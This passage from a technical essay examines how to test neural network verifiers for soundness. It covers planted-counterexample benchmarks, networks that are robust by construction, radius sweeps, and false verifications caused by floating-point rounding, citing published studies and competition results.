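These faults are very large. On these networks, a verifier could make its bounds 20% too narrow, or lose a third of its subproblems, and still pass. Zhou and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that the benchmark is effective. It shows that SoundnessBench catches gross errors but misses moderate ones, at least in the one setting they tried, where all four networks have a single convolutional layer and both tools split only on inputs.

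A verifier with a small bug probably runs out of time before it can return a wrong proof, so the test doesn't reveal the bug. Every coordinate of a planted counterexample has moved by at least 98% of the radius, so a verifier that shrinks the radius by 3% excludes that counterexample from its region. But it must still prove the property on the rest of the region, and these networks are hard to verify. Even without a bug, α,β-CROWN with input splitting verified only 35% of the ordinary instances on them.

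The same explanation fits the dropped pieces. If each split creates two pieces, an average of 2(1 − β) survive. At β = 0.1 the average is 1.8, so the number of open pieces still grows quickly, even though a piece that should appear after ten splits has a 65% chance of having been lost by then. At β = 0.45 the average is only 1.1, so the verifier has a much better chance of finishing within 100 seconds.

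Checking sampled points against the verifier's own region is far more sensitive to a wrong radius than SoundnessBench is. If a network has 25 inputs and the radius is 10% too small, a random point from the correct region falls outside the verifier's region 93% of the time. SoundnessBench would have missed that fault in both tools. But it requires only verdicts, so it also works on closed-source tools.

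### Small synthetic networks

The networks in SoundnessBench have between 10 and 75 inputs, and the data are random numbers with random labels. Zhou and colleagues defend the random data by comparing their approach to fuzzing, in which testers feed a program artificial inputs to make it fail. They add that larger networks would cause more timeouts, or exceed what some verifiers support, without exposing more bugs.

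The argument is convincing for a faulty layer rule, which is often wrong at any size. The pooling fault did not depend on whether the images were realistic. The argument is less convincing for bugs that appear only at scale, for example when a tool has to divide its work into batches to fit into memory.

A more specific limitation is that the benchmark has only two classes, so a counterexample can be misclassified in only one way. With ten classes, the verifier would have to rule out nine wrong classes. The false "verified" verdicts that Troxell and colleagues found in another test came from mishandling a list of alternatives like this, so a two-class benchmark could not have exposed that bug.

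### The competition version

VNN-COMP has used a version of SoundnessBench since 2025. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it, and Huan Zhang, who co-leads that team, is also an author of the original SoundnessBench paper. A team that proposes a test with secret answers has an advantage if it also takes the test.

In 2025 the benchmark's description disclosed, in bold type, that every instance has a counterexample. Entrants still had to find the counterexamples to earn points, but they could avoid any penalty by setting their tool never to report "verified" on this benchmark. Nothing suggests that anyone did so, but the original design included ordinary instances to prevent it. After the disclosure, the absence of false "verified" reports is weaker evidence that a tool is sound.

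The competition networks also leave out average pooling, tanh and vision transformers, and all the real faults involved at least one of these. Apart from operations that rearrange the data, the networks contain only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU. The original benchmark had 16 networks of this kind, with 137 hidden counterexamples, and no verifier gave a false verification on them.

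When the organisers of the 2025 competition checked counterexamples without a tolerance, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV had no incorrect results in the main track, which included SoundnessBench. NeuralSAT had five across the track and CORA had two, so they had at most that many on SoundnessBench. These counts would omit any false verification that no competing tool refuted.

The 2026 version has 60 instances on two networks, and Ladner and colleagues list a total time budget of 2.5 hours, or 150 seconds per instance on average. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, received its only main-track penalty of the year on it. The tool either reported "verified" on an instance where a rival found the counterexample, or supplied a counterexample that the organisers rejected. PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Vibecheck also entered and had no incorrect results in the main track.

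### Networks that are robust by construction

Troxell and colleagues took the opposite approach in VeriStress-GT, a program that generates networks together with a mathematical argument that they are robust. They used nine constructions to produce 225 instances. Two of the constructions, one exact-radius and one polynomial, produced 53 of these instances, which lie close to the point where the property would fail.

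The constant-on-box construction is the simplest. For one input x, it starts with

p(x) = t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b),

where the region lies between a and b. Suppose the region is [−0.1, 0.1], with a = −0.2, b = 0.2 and t = 1. For every x in the region, a − x and x − b are both negative, so both ReLUs return 0 and p(x) is exactly 1. With more inputs, the construction does the same for each coordinate, and the whole region collapses to a single point.

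Any network can follow, however deep. It receives the same values for every input in the region, so its output is also the same. If the correct class scores highest for one input in the region, it scores highest for all of them, which completes the proof.

This test is easy. Plain interval arithmetic is enough to prove that both ReLUs are off, and the verifier then only has to run the rest of the network, up to 50 layers, on a single point. The four tools that could process these networks solved all five instances in about four to six seconds each.

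The paired-bias construction is harder. It uses pairs of neurons that receive the same value s but add different constants to it, b and c, with b larger than c. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) ≥ 0 for every s.

The score of the correct class is a positive constant Γ plus the average of many such differences, and all other scores are 0. The margin is therefore at least Γ for every input.

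A single pair with s in [−1, 1], b = 0.1, c = −0.1 and Γ = 0.05 shows why verifiers struggle. The true minimum of the margin is 0.05, reached when s is −0.1 or less and both neurons are off. Interval bounds allow the first neuron to be 0 while the second is 0.9, which gives a lower bound of 0.05 − 0.9 = −0.85. The best linear bounds for the two neurons separately give −0.355, which is still too low to prove that the margin is positive.

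Splitting the range of s at −0.1 and 0.1 solves the problem for one pair. The difference is 0 when s is below −0.1, s + 0.1 when s is between −0.1 and 0.1, and 0.2 when s is above 0.1. But the construction repeats its pairs at every position of an image, so a network with 32 pairs per position has 8,192 pairs on a 16-by-16 image.

The test can miss bugs that make the verifier misread the input region or an earlier layer. The proof shows that the property holds for every possible s, so it still holds after such a misreading, and the verifier can return the correct verdict for the wrong problem.

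Troxell and colleagues use five other constructions, each with its own proof:

- MEAP (mutually exclusive activation patterns) pairs neurons whose inputs always add up to a positive constant 2γ. At least one of the two must be γ or more, but a verifier that bounds them separately has to allow for both being off.
- Input-corner stress uses a margin that curves downwards in every direction, so its minimum is at a corner of the region. The generator evaluates the corners and then sets a constant so that the minimum equals a chosen positive number.
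- The deep contractive construction uses convolutional blocks that each shrink differences between inputs by at least a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.7 and ten blocks, a change of 0.02 in the input can change the features by at most 0.00057, and the correct class starts with a larger lead than the resulting change in its score.
- Fixed-ordering attention concerns attention layers, which compute weighted averages over parts of the input. The generator calculates how far any score can move within the region and makes the initial lead more than twice as large.
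- Dominant-key attention gives one part of the input far more weight than all the others together. If it has nine times their combined weight, it contributes at least 90% of the average, which limits how much the output can change.

### What the robust networks showed

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers with a limit of 600 seconds per instance. The table shows the number of correct "verified" verdicts on the seven constructions. A dash means the published chart marks the networks as unsupported.

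| Construction | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-on-box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Paired-bias | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| MEAP | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | – |
| Input-corner stress | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | – |
| Deep contractive | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fixed-ordering attention | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | – | – |
| Dominant-key attention | 18 | 18 | 18 | – | – | – |

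The tools differ most on MEAP, where PyRAT verified all 14 instances in an average of 21 seconds and Marabou verified two. On the deep contractive networks they differ little except in speed. nnenum took two seconds on average and NeuralSAT almost four minutes.

Across the 225 instances, Marabou gave five false falsifications, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT gave none, so all 32 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to verify ended in a timeout or "unknown". Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false falsifications to numerical tolerances.

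The five tools together reported "verified" 765 times, according to the published totals. (The totals list 102 for nnenum, but its results in the chart add up to 105.) All of these verdicts were necessarily correct, so they are no evidence of soundness.

Only α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could process the dominant-key networks, for example, and both rely on auto_LiRPA. If that library's rule for this kind of attention made bounds too narrow, the results could have looked the same.

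### Explaining why a verifier could not decide

An "unknown" verdict gives no information about soundness, so a tester wants instances that the tool can decide. Troxell and colleagues propose a difficulty profile of five numbers that help predict whether it can. The table applies their definitions to the small example with margin 0.8 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), at radius 0.5.

| Component | Meaning | Value in the example |
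|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin | Smallest margin among sampled inputs | 0.3 |
| Interval gap | Sampled minimum minus the interval lower bound, divided by the size of the sampled minimum | (0.3 + 0.2) / 0.3 ≈ 1.7 |
| Unstable fraction | Share of neurons that could be on or off | 2 out of 2 |
| Local-region complexity | Logarithm of the number of different gradients found in the samples | log 2 ≈ 0.7 |
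| Effective gradient dimension | Roughly how many inputs the margin depends on at once | 1 |

Of 90 digit-classification instances from an older competition benchmark, the last 16 had interval gaps of at least 200,000, far above the others. Tighter bounds would probably help more than faster splitting for these 16. On image networks from another benchmark, seven instances that at most two of the five verifiers could solve had effective dimensions above 1,000.

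The profile describes how difficult an instance is and can't replace the known answer. Its minimum margin comes from sampling, which would very probably miss the hidden counterexample in a SoundnessBench instance and give a positive minimum.

### Turning a robust network into a test for false verification

Some of these constructions can also produce false properties with known counterexamples. The input-corner construction gives the exact minimum of the margin and the corner where it occurs. If the minimum is 0.05, a tester can subtract 0.06 from the score of the correct class, which makes the margin at that corner −0.01 and the property false. An attack may find the corner quickly, so the tester would have to filter the instances as Zhou and colleagues did.

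The kind of ReLU used in the constant-on-box construction can hide a counterexample without any training. Take 25 inputs between −1 and 1 and the margin

h(x) = 0.05 − ReLU(x₁ + … + x₂₅ − 24.9).

At the corner where every input is 1, the sum is 25 and the margin is −0.05. Almost everywhere else the ReLU is off and the margin is exactly 0.05, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Sampling corners at random is also unlikely to find this one, since there are about 34 million.

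A sound verifier that uses intervals computes an upper bound of 25 on the sum and a lower bound of −0.05 on the margin, so it doesn't report "verified". If a bug shrinks the radius by 1%, the upper bound on the sum falls to 24.75, the ReLU appears to be always off, and the verifier wrongly reports "verified". Any reduction of more than 0.2% has this effect, whereas on the trained networks the reduction had to be at least 26%.

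The difference arises because nothing else in this network is hard to verify, so no timeout can hide the fault. But the test exercises only one sum and one ReLU, which is very little of the verifier's code. To test another layer in the same way, the tester has to work out by hand where its output is largest and set the threshold just below that maximum.

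## Tracing where the verdict changes

Each test problem in the previous section has one fixed radius and produces one verdict. A tester can also run a verifier on the same network and starting input at many radii. The radius at which the verdict stops being "verified" can reveal a fault that would not show up in a single verdict.

### Three boundaries

The word "boundary" has at least three meanings in this field, and they are easy to mix up.

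The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the margin is zero. It depends only on the network and the property. In the small example, where the margin is 0.8 − |x|, the boundary consists of 0.8 and −0.8.

The radius at which the verdict changes also depends on the verifier. With a perfect verifier, it changes at the critical radius, the distance from the starting input to the nearest point on the decision boundary, which is 0.8 here. A sound but imprecise verifier stops reporting "verified" at a smaller radius. An unsound one may keep reporting "verified" past 0.8.

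The verdict boundary is a depth in the tree of subproblems that branch and bound creates. The term comes from *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to make verifiers faster rather than to test them. At r = 0.6, interval bounds give the small example's margin a lower bound of −0.4, which is too low to prove that the margin is positive. Splitting once at zero raises the lower bound to 0.2 on both halves, so the verdict boundary is at depth one.

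### The radius sweep

Enlarging the radius only adds inputs to the region. A property that holds at one radius therefore holds at every smaller one, and a counterexample at one radius is still a counterexample at every larger one. A tester can use this as follows:

1. Pick a starting input with a positive margin and switch off the verifier's opening attack.
2. Run a separate attack and measure how far the closest counterexample is from the starting input. This distance is the attacked radius.
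3. Starting from a small radius, keep doubling it until the verifier no longer reports "verified", then bisect between the last success and the first failure. The result is the verified radius.
4. Run the verifier at the attacked radius and at several larger ones, in case "verified" comes back.
5. If the verifier reports "verified" at or above the attacked radius, it is unsound. If the verified radius is smaller than the attacked one, the correct answer in the gap is unknown. The tester can narrow the gap by bisecting it and giving both programs more time at each midpoint.

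Some odd-looking sequences of verdicts are harmless:

| Verdicts as the radius grows | What follows |
|---|---|
| Verified, unknown, falsified | Nothing unusual |
| Verified, unknown, verified | No contradiction |
| Falsified with a valid counterexample, then unknown | The tool missed a counterexample it had already found, but this is not a soundness error |
| Falsified with a valid counterexample, then verified | The "verified" verdict is false |

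The verifier can return "unknown" at some radii and not at others in between, because changing the radius changes which neurons can switch on or off, and therefore the order in which the verifier splits cases.

### The sweep on the small example

The table gives the lower bound on the margin for three rules from the earlier section on computed bounds: intervals, the sound line x/2 + r/2, and the faulty line x/2 + r/4. The verifier runs no attack and makes no splits, so it reports "verified" if the bound is positive and "unknown" otherwise.

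| Radius | Correct answer | Intervals (0.8 − 2r) | Sound line (0.8 − r) | Faulty line (0.8 − r/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Holds | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | Holds | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | Fails | −1.2 | −0.2 | **0.3** |
| 1.5 | Fails | −2.2 | −0.7 | **0.05** |
| 1.7 | Fails | −2.6 | −0.9 | −0.05 |

The verdict changes at 0.4 with intervals, at 0.8 with the sound line and at 1.6 with the faulty line. Only radii from 0.8 up to 1.6 expose the fault, because "verified" is the right answer below 0.8, and the faulty bound is inconclusive at 1.6 and above. If the opening attack were switched on, the tool would find a counterexample at every radius of 0.8 or more, and all its verdicts would be right.

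Smaller faults produce wrong verdicts over a narrower range of radii. If the faulty line is x/2 + 0.49r, the verifier is wrong only between 0.8 and about 0.816. A sweep that tries 0.75 and then 0.85 misses this range, so step 4 includes the attacked radius itself.

Looseness can also hide a fault completely. Suppose that, on some larger network, a correct verifier can prove the property only up to 90% of the critical radius. A fault that increases the largest radius it can prove by 2% raises this to about 92%, which is still below the critical radius, so no contradiction appears.

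### Why bisecting with one tool isn't a test

Researchers often use bisection to measure how robust a network is. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which each "verified" verdict raises the lower end of an interval, each "falsified" verdict lowers the upper end, and the search stops once the two ends are close enough.

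This works well if the verifier is sound, but it can't show that the verifier is unsound. The search never returns to a radius below one that the tool has verified, so the two ends can't cross, whatever the verdicts are. With the faulty line again, splitting allowed and the attack still off, a search between 0 and 2 verifies 1 and 1.5, falsifies 1.75 and 1.625, verifies 1.5625, and closes in on 1.6. This is twice the true value, although it looks like a clean measurement. The separate attack reveals the error.

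A full sweep also takes a lot of computation. Elsaleh and colleagues tried to find the critical radius to within 0.001 for each of 1,000 handwritten digits, on a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Marabou found it for 160 of them within the time limit.

Their own method raised this to 185. It saves combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has ruled out and reuses them at smaller radii. They prove this is sound, since a combination impossible in a large region is also impossible in any smaller region inside it. A tester should still switch reuse off at first, because one combination ruled out by mistake would affect every smaller radius in the search. Verifying the same radius with and without reuse is then a useful extra test, since the two verdicts must not contradict each other.

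A tool with both a complete and an incomplete mode can also be checked against itself. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) computes radii with ERAN, which has both modes. Bisecting with the complete mode approaches the exact radius, while the incomplete mode usually reaches only a smaller one. If the incomplete mode verifies a radius at which the complete mode finds a valid counterexample, ERAN is unsound.

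### Real verifiers at attacked radii

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) tested a verifier on networks that classify handwritten digits. They moved each image in tiny steps towards the decision boundary until the network's answer changed. Then they measured the distance from the original image and tested whether the verifier would prove the network robust at exactly that radius. A sound verifier should never do so, because the altered image lies within that radius and gets a different answer.

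| Verifier | Network | Attacked radii | Wrongly verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | One hidden neuron, two classes | 2,078 | 53 (2.6%) |
| Mixed-integer solver (Gurobi) | 100 hidden neurons, hidden-layer weights kept positive | 8,406 | 5,108 (60.8%) |
| Mixed-integer solver (Gurobi) | 100 hidden neurons, ordinary training | 9,671 | 1,531 (15.8%) |

These rates are alarming, but they apply to inputs right at the boundary. Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to rounding. They also computed the distances in ordinary computer arithmetic, so some inputs may lie very slightly outside the radius.

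To tell a rounding error from a wrong rule, a tester can raise the radius by, say, 1%. The counterexample is then clearly inside the region, so a tool whose only problem is rounding should stop reporting "verified". With the faulty line in the small example, the tool would keep reporting "verified" up to twice the critical radius.

The verification competition has used a similar pair of searches to choose its problems. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the proposers of the OVAL21 benchmark ran one binary search for the largest radius at which an attack fails and another for the smallest radius at which a simple bounding method fails to prove robustness. They then chose a radius two-thirds of the way from the smaller result to the larger.

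That is a sensible way to get hard instances, but it puts them in the gap where nobody knows the right answer. The formula also ignores which search gave the smaller result, so if the bounding method were unsound and "proved" radii beyond the attacked one, the two results would swap order without the formula showing it. Anyone who runs these searches should compare the results before combining them.

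### Computing the critical radius exactly

VeriStress-GT, the generator of robust networks from the previous section, has a construction that avoids the gap by calculating the critical radius. It uses a mixed-integer program, which is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input s between l and u, with l negative and u positive, and output z. In a standard encoding, a variable a that must be 0 or 1 records whether the neuron is on:

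z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ s − l·(1 − a).

These constraints force z = s when a is 1 and z = 0 when a is 0, so the program describes the network exactly.

For each wrong class, the solver finds the smallest change to the input that makes that class score at least as high as the correct one. The size of the smallest of these changes is the critical radius, and the property holds at any radius below it.

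Troxell and colleagues built 31 such instances, each with 50 inputs, five classes and two hidden layers of up to 100 neurons. They used radii ranging from 50% to at least 99.99% of the critical value. NeuralSAT verified 27 of the 31, nnenum 24, and α,β-CROWN, Marabou and PyRAT 19 each. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN share a bounding library, so the difference in their results probably comes from how they search.

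Troxell and colleagues attribute false falsifications to numerical tolerances. This is plausible for the several that occur at 99.9% of the critical radius. If the critical radius is 0.05, for example, those instances are only 0.00005 below it. But the labels also come from a numerical solver, and they don't name the solver or give its tolerances.

Such a solver tracks the best solution found so far and a lower limit that no solution can beat, and it stops when the two are close enough. If it stops at a difference of 0.01% and the generator uses the best solution found as the critical radius, the true radius may be up to 0.01% smaller than the reported one. An instance at 99.9% of the reported radius is still safe, but one at 99.99% has no margin, and its property might be false. Using the lower limit as the critical radius would remove this risk.

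Solvers also accept slight violations of the constraints. If a solver treats a = 0.00001 as 0 and u is 1,000, a neuron that should be off can output 0.01. This extra freedom tends to make the reported critical radius too small. A "holds" label is then still right, but a "fails" label just above the reported radius may be wrong. The tester can check that label by running the network on the solver's solution.

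In tests by Jin and colleagues, a mixed-integer solver accepted thousands of attacked radii, which is a reason for caution here. They measured Euclidean distance, which makes the constraints quadratic, so the rates don't carry over to this construction. I would trust the labels at 50% or 90% of the critical radius but would want a further check at 99.99%.

 If the input that a tool returned is still a valid counterexample in higher precision, the label is wrong rather than the tool.

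### A fault just above the critical radius

Troxell and colleagues also generated instances with a radius slightly larger than the critical one, where the property fails. These instances exposed the false verifications by one popular verifier mentioned earlier. They did not name the tool because they had to remain anonymous to the paper's reviewers.

With five classes, a counterexample can take four forms, one for each wrong class. The property file lists these as alternatives joined by "or". A verifier may report "verified" only after ruling out all of them. This tool had an optional routine that tried a mixed-integer program before the main search, and the routine appeared to return the result for the last alternative it checked. If an earlier alternative had a counterexample and the last one had none, the tool could report "verified".

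Testing at radii close to the critical one is a good way to catch this error. Suppose the four wrong classes, in file order, first become reachable at radii 0.10, 0.14, 0.19 and 0.12, so the critical radius is 0.10. The last class has no counterexample until 0.12, so the routine is wrong from 0.10 up to 0.12. At 0.15 it gives the right verdict again, because the last class now has a counterexample. Bisecting with this tool alone would give a plausible but wrong critical radius of 0.12.

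If the last class in the file is also the first to become reachable, the fault doesn't show at any radius. With four wrong classes in random order, this happens a quarter of the time, so a tester should try several networks. Reversing the order of the classes is another quick test, because the order shouldn't affect the answer.

The corrected routine returns "falsified" as soon as one alternative has a counterexample, "verified" only if it has ruled out every alternative, and "unknown" otherwise.

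### Starting from the decision boundary

The polynomial construction in VeriStress-GT works in the opposite direction, first picking a point on the decision boundary and then placing the starting input near it. Its networks raise each hidden value to a fixed power instead of applying ReLU, so the margin is a polynomial in the inputs.

To find a boundary point, the generator draws a random line through the input space. Along that line the margin is a polynomial in one variable, and each real root gives a point on the decision boundary. The generator then moves every coordinate of a boundary point by 0.02 in the direction that raises the margin, and uses the result as the starting input. The region's radius is 0.02 minus a small buffer, so the known boundary point lies just outside it.

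The region may still contain another part of the boundary. For example, with one input x, the margin x(0.03 − x) is zero at 0 and at 0.03. The generator starts at the boundary point 0 and steps to 0.02. With a buffer of 0.005, the region is [0.005, 0.035], which excludes 0 but contains 0.03, so the property fails.

To rule this out, Troxell and colleagues search the region for the smallest squared margin, starting from 50 random points. They discard the instance if any search finds a squared margin below 0.000001, which means a margin within 0.001 of zero.

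This check provides evidence rather than proof, because the searches may miss the smallest value. If 1% of starting points lead to the other part of the boundary, all 50 searches miss it 61% of the time. That share must be about 5.8% for at least one search to find it 95% of the time. The result also depends on the scale of the network's outputs. Multiplying them by 100 doesn't change the correct answer, but it multiplies the squared margin by 10,000, so a search that stops just short of the boundary may no longer fall below the threshold.

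The labels are still probably right. Nobody trained these networks to hide counterexamples, as Zhou and colleagues did for SoundnessBench, and none of the three tools that could run on the 22 instances falsified any of them. Troxell and colleagues describe all 225 of their instances as having analytic proofs, but for these 22 the last step of the proof is a numerical search. The 27 "verified" verdicts on them are therefore likely, but not certain, to be correct.

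α,β-CROWN gave 16 of those verdicts and NeuralSAT 11, while PyRAT timed out on every instance. The size of the buffer made a large difference:

| Buffer | Instances | α,β-CROWN verified | NeuralSAT verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| 0.002 or less | 6 | 4 | 0 |

To catch false verifications, a tester can instead make the radius slightly larger than 0.02. The known boundary point is then inside the region, and running the network on an input just beyond it confirms that the property fails. One counterexample is enough, so other parts of the boundary no longer matter. An attack would probably find this point quickly, so the tester should again switch off the verifier's own attack.

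### What the depth of the tree can reveal

Ordinary branch and bound works down each path of the tree one split at a time. Ren and colleagues skip ahead, because the lower bound usually rises with every split. Their simpler method doubles its step length until it reaches a subproblem the verifier can prove, then bisects back to find the shallowest such subproblem. A faster version predicts the depth from how quickly the bound is rising. On 500 instances across five networks, it cut the average time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN.

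The depth alone is weak evidence of soundness. At r = 0.6, the small example needs one split with intervals and none with the sound line. It also needs none with the faulty line, so a shallow verdict boundary may come from good bounds or from wrong ones.

A bound that falls after a split is more informative. A valid lower bound for a region also holds for both of its halves. At r = 2, the faulty line gives the small example a lower bound of −0.2. After a split at zero, both halves have a lower bound of −1.2, which is the exact minimum, so the earlier bound was wrong. With the sound line, the bound is −1.2 both before and after the split. The drop reveals the fault even though the final verdict at this radius is correct.

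A drop doesn't prove a fault by itself, because the later bound may be looser. α,β-CROWN adjusts its linear bounds after each split, and Ren and colleagues found that this sometimes lowers them. On four of their networks, between 97.4% and 98.8% of paths had no drop, but on the fifth, which has four layers of 256 neurons, only 72.3% had none. At each drop, a tester can search for an input whose margin is below the earlier bound. Finding one would show that the earlier bound was unsound.

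## Soundness in real arithmetic and soundness on a computer

Most of the faults in the earlier sections come from a wrong rule or a lost piece of the region. A verifier can also give a false verification when every rule in it is right, because computers round numbers. That makes the word "sound" ambiguous. A developer who uses it may be making any of three claims:

- Sound on paper: the algorithm would be sound if every calculation were exact.
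- Sound for the exact network: the program's bounds contain the values that the network would produce in exact arithmetic, even though the program itself rounds.
- Sound for the deployed network: the bounds contain the values that the network computes on the hardware and software where it will run.

Users need a verifier that is sound for the deployed network, but the proofs in verification papers usually show only that the algorithm is sound in real arithmetic.

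### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most network values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits. It can hold 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217, which it rounds back to 16,777,216. Now take the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216.

A program that evaluates the sum from left to right loses the 1 in the first addition and gets 0. A program that subtracts the large numbers first gets 1, which is correct.

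A neuron may add thousands of products, and the software usually adds them in whichever order runs fastest. *TAO* (2025), which presents a protocol for checking that somebody else has run a network correctly, lists order-dependent sums, merged operations and scheduling among the reasons a deployed network can give different outputs for the same input.

The short sum also shows how bounds can contain the exact output but miss the deployed one. Suppose a neuron computes this sum from left to right, so its deployed value is 0, and the property requires a value above 0.5. A verifier that does the subtraction first gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact value. It therefore reports "verified", which is correct for the exact network, but the deployed network violates the property.

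More precision doesn't help, because in the 64-bit format, float64, the verifier gets exactly 1 in either order. To cover the deployed value, it has to repeat the deployed calculation in the same order and format, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. It then gets [0, 2], which contains both 0 and 1. If the order can change from run to run, the verifier has to cover every possible order. An attacker who knows the deployment environment could build a network that behaves well in exact arithmetic but badly on one kind of machine.

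### The first systematic demonstrations

Verifiers had occasionally given wrong results on large benchmarks before anyone tried to provoke such errors. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did so with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the network into a mixed-integer program and passes it to Gurobi.

They trained one network on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10, using a standard method for making networks robust. From each dataset they took 32 test images that MIPVerify had verified, and dimmed each one until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness. Then they searched the region for an image that the network misclassified. They repeated the search for five ways in which the PyTorch library can compute a convolution, which gives 320 cases.

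The search refuted MIPVerify's claim in 82 of them, 66 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on the digits. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82, which is half of the 64 cases that used it. The other four methods accounted for between 8 and 18 each.

These results show that MIPVerify is not sound for the deployed network, but not how much of the error came from Gurobi's rounding and how much from PyTorch's.

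Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds. It verified 29 of the 32 original digit images, but its bounds were too loose to verify any of the dimmed ones, so it made no claims about them that could be refuted. By choosing the network's weights as well as the input, Jia and Rinard still got CROWN to make a claim that they refuted for all five convolution methods.

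The other early demonstration targeted the solver's own arithmetic. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built small networks in which large numbers cancel, much as in the short sum, and tested MIPVerify on them with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. Every network had a counterexample, but MIPVerify missed it in all 8,500 parameter settings with each of the three solvers.

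They then used the same effect to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. A small change to one corner pixel shifted the network's answer to the next digit. The change fitted inside the region around every test image, so 100% of the images were open to attack. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the classifier without the backdoor. The backdoor also works in exact arithmetic, so MIPVerify was not sound even for the exact network.

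### Counterexamples to a certifier that never rounds

Exact arithmetic inside the verifier would have prevented the error with the backdoor, but it doesn't make the verifier sound for the deployed network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that computes only with exact fractions and that its developers had formally proved correct, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

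The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the margin at the starting input is larger than L times the radius, no input in the region can reduce it to zero. Because L covers the whole input space, L times the radius usually overstates how far the margin can fall inside one small region. This slack may be enough to absorb rounding errors, but that is not guaranteed.

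A verifier that is sound in real arithmetic isn't always sound on a computer. On each of three ordinary float32 networks, Murray collected 30 pairs of inputs that refuted a certificate, but the radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. A second search, for refutations of certified test images at the radii people normally use, covered the ordinary networks first and then copies with manipulated weights.

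| | Handwritten digits | Fashion MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius (Euclidean distance) | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Certificates refuted, ordinary weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certificates refuted, manipulated weights | 24 (0.25%) | 204 (2.5%) | 370 (7.9%) |

The manipulation greatly increased the rounding errors but left the Lipschitz constants unchanged, so the certifier could not detect it. Test accuracy also hardly changed, falling from 98.40% to 98.33% on the digits.

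### Do ordinary networks have this problem?

One objection is that researchers designed the worst cases to mislead. Nobody trains a network to add and subtract huge numbers that cancel, so a verifier that fails on such networks may still be reliable on ordinary ones.

The measurements on ordinary networks mostly support this. The second row of the table contains only zeros. Zombori and colleagues also changed every weight of the digit classifier without the backdoor by a random amount of up to one part in a million, and MIPVerify gave the same result as before on every test image. A single float32 operation has a relative rounding error of at most about 0.06 parts in a million, so the verdicts can't have depended on differences that small.

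When ordinary networks do fail, the margin is usually almost zero somewhere in the region. Jia and Rinard dimmed their images until the margin was that small, and Jin and colleagues placed their images at the decision boundary. The false falsifications at 99.9% of the critical radius fit the same pattern.

This reassurance is limited because the search that produced the zero counts can miss counterexamples and covered only three networks in float32. In the 16-bit format float16, which has far fewer digits, Murray found counterexamples on the same networks at radii between about 0.0004 and 0.009. These radii are much closer to the ones people use, so the float32 results shouldn't reassure anyone who deploys in a shorter format.

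A guarantee has to cover every network for which somebody claims it, not only ordinary ones. Jia and Rinard give the example of a user who relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network. Zombori and colleagues expect that authorities may one day use verifiers to certify AI systems. In both situations, the supplier has a reason to cheat and could submit a network that is out of the ordinary.

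How much rounding matters depends on who is using the verifier. A company that trains its own float32 network and verifies it at the usual radii is probably at greater risk from a wrong rule, such as the pooling fault in auto_LiRPA, than from rounding. A buyer who checks a stranger's network should treat rounding as a serious risk.

### Remedies and their costs

The standard way to make a verifier sound for the exact network is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT offers it only on CPUs because its GPU version depends on PyTorch, which gives no control over the direction of rounding.

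Accounting for rounding makes a verifier slower and less precise. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot attribute PyRAT's slowness on CPUs to repeated switching of rounding modes. ERAN's GPU version, GPUPoly, also accounts for rounding, and it certified almost nothing on four of the five float32 image networks in Murray's comparison.

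Higher precision makes the verifier's own rounding errors much smaller and is easy to use where the software supports it. But it doesn't guarantee soundness by itself, and it brings the verifier's result closer to the behavior of the exact network rather than the deployed one.

Users can instead fix the deployment environment, so that the verifier has to model only one calculation. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers state which implementations their guarantee covers. The guarantee then lapses whenever somebody changes the hardware or updates a library. Making every run repeatable also slows the network down. Zombori and colleagues point out that, without repeatable runs, parallel hardware can carry out the same addition in exponentially many ways, and a verifier would have to allow for all of them.

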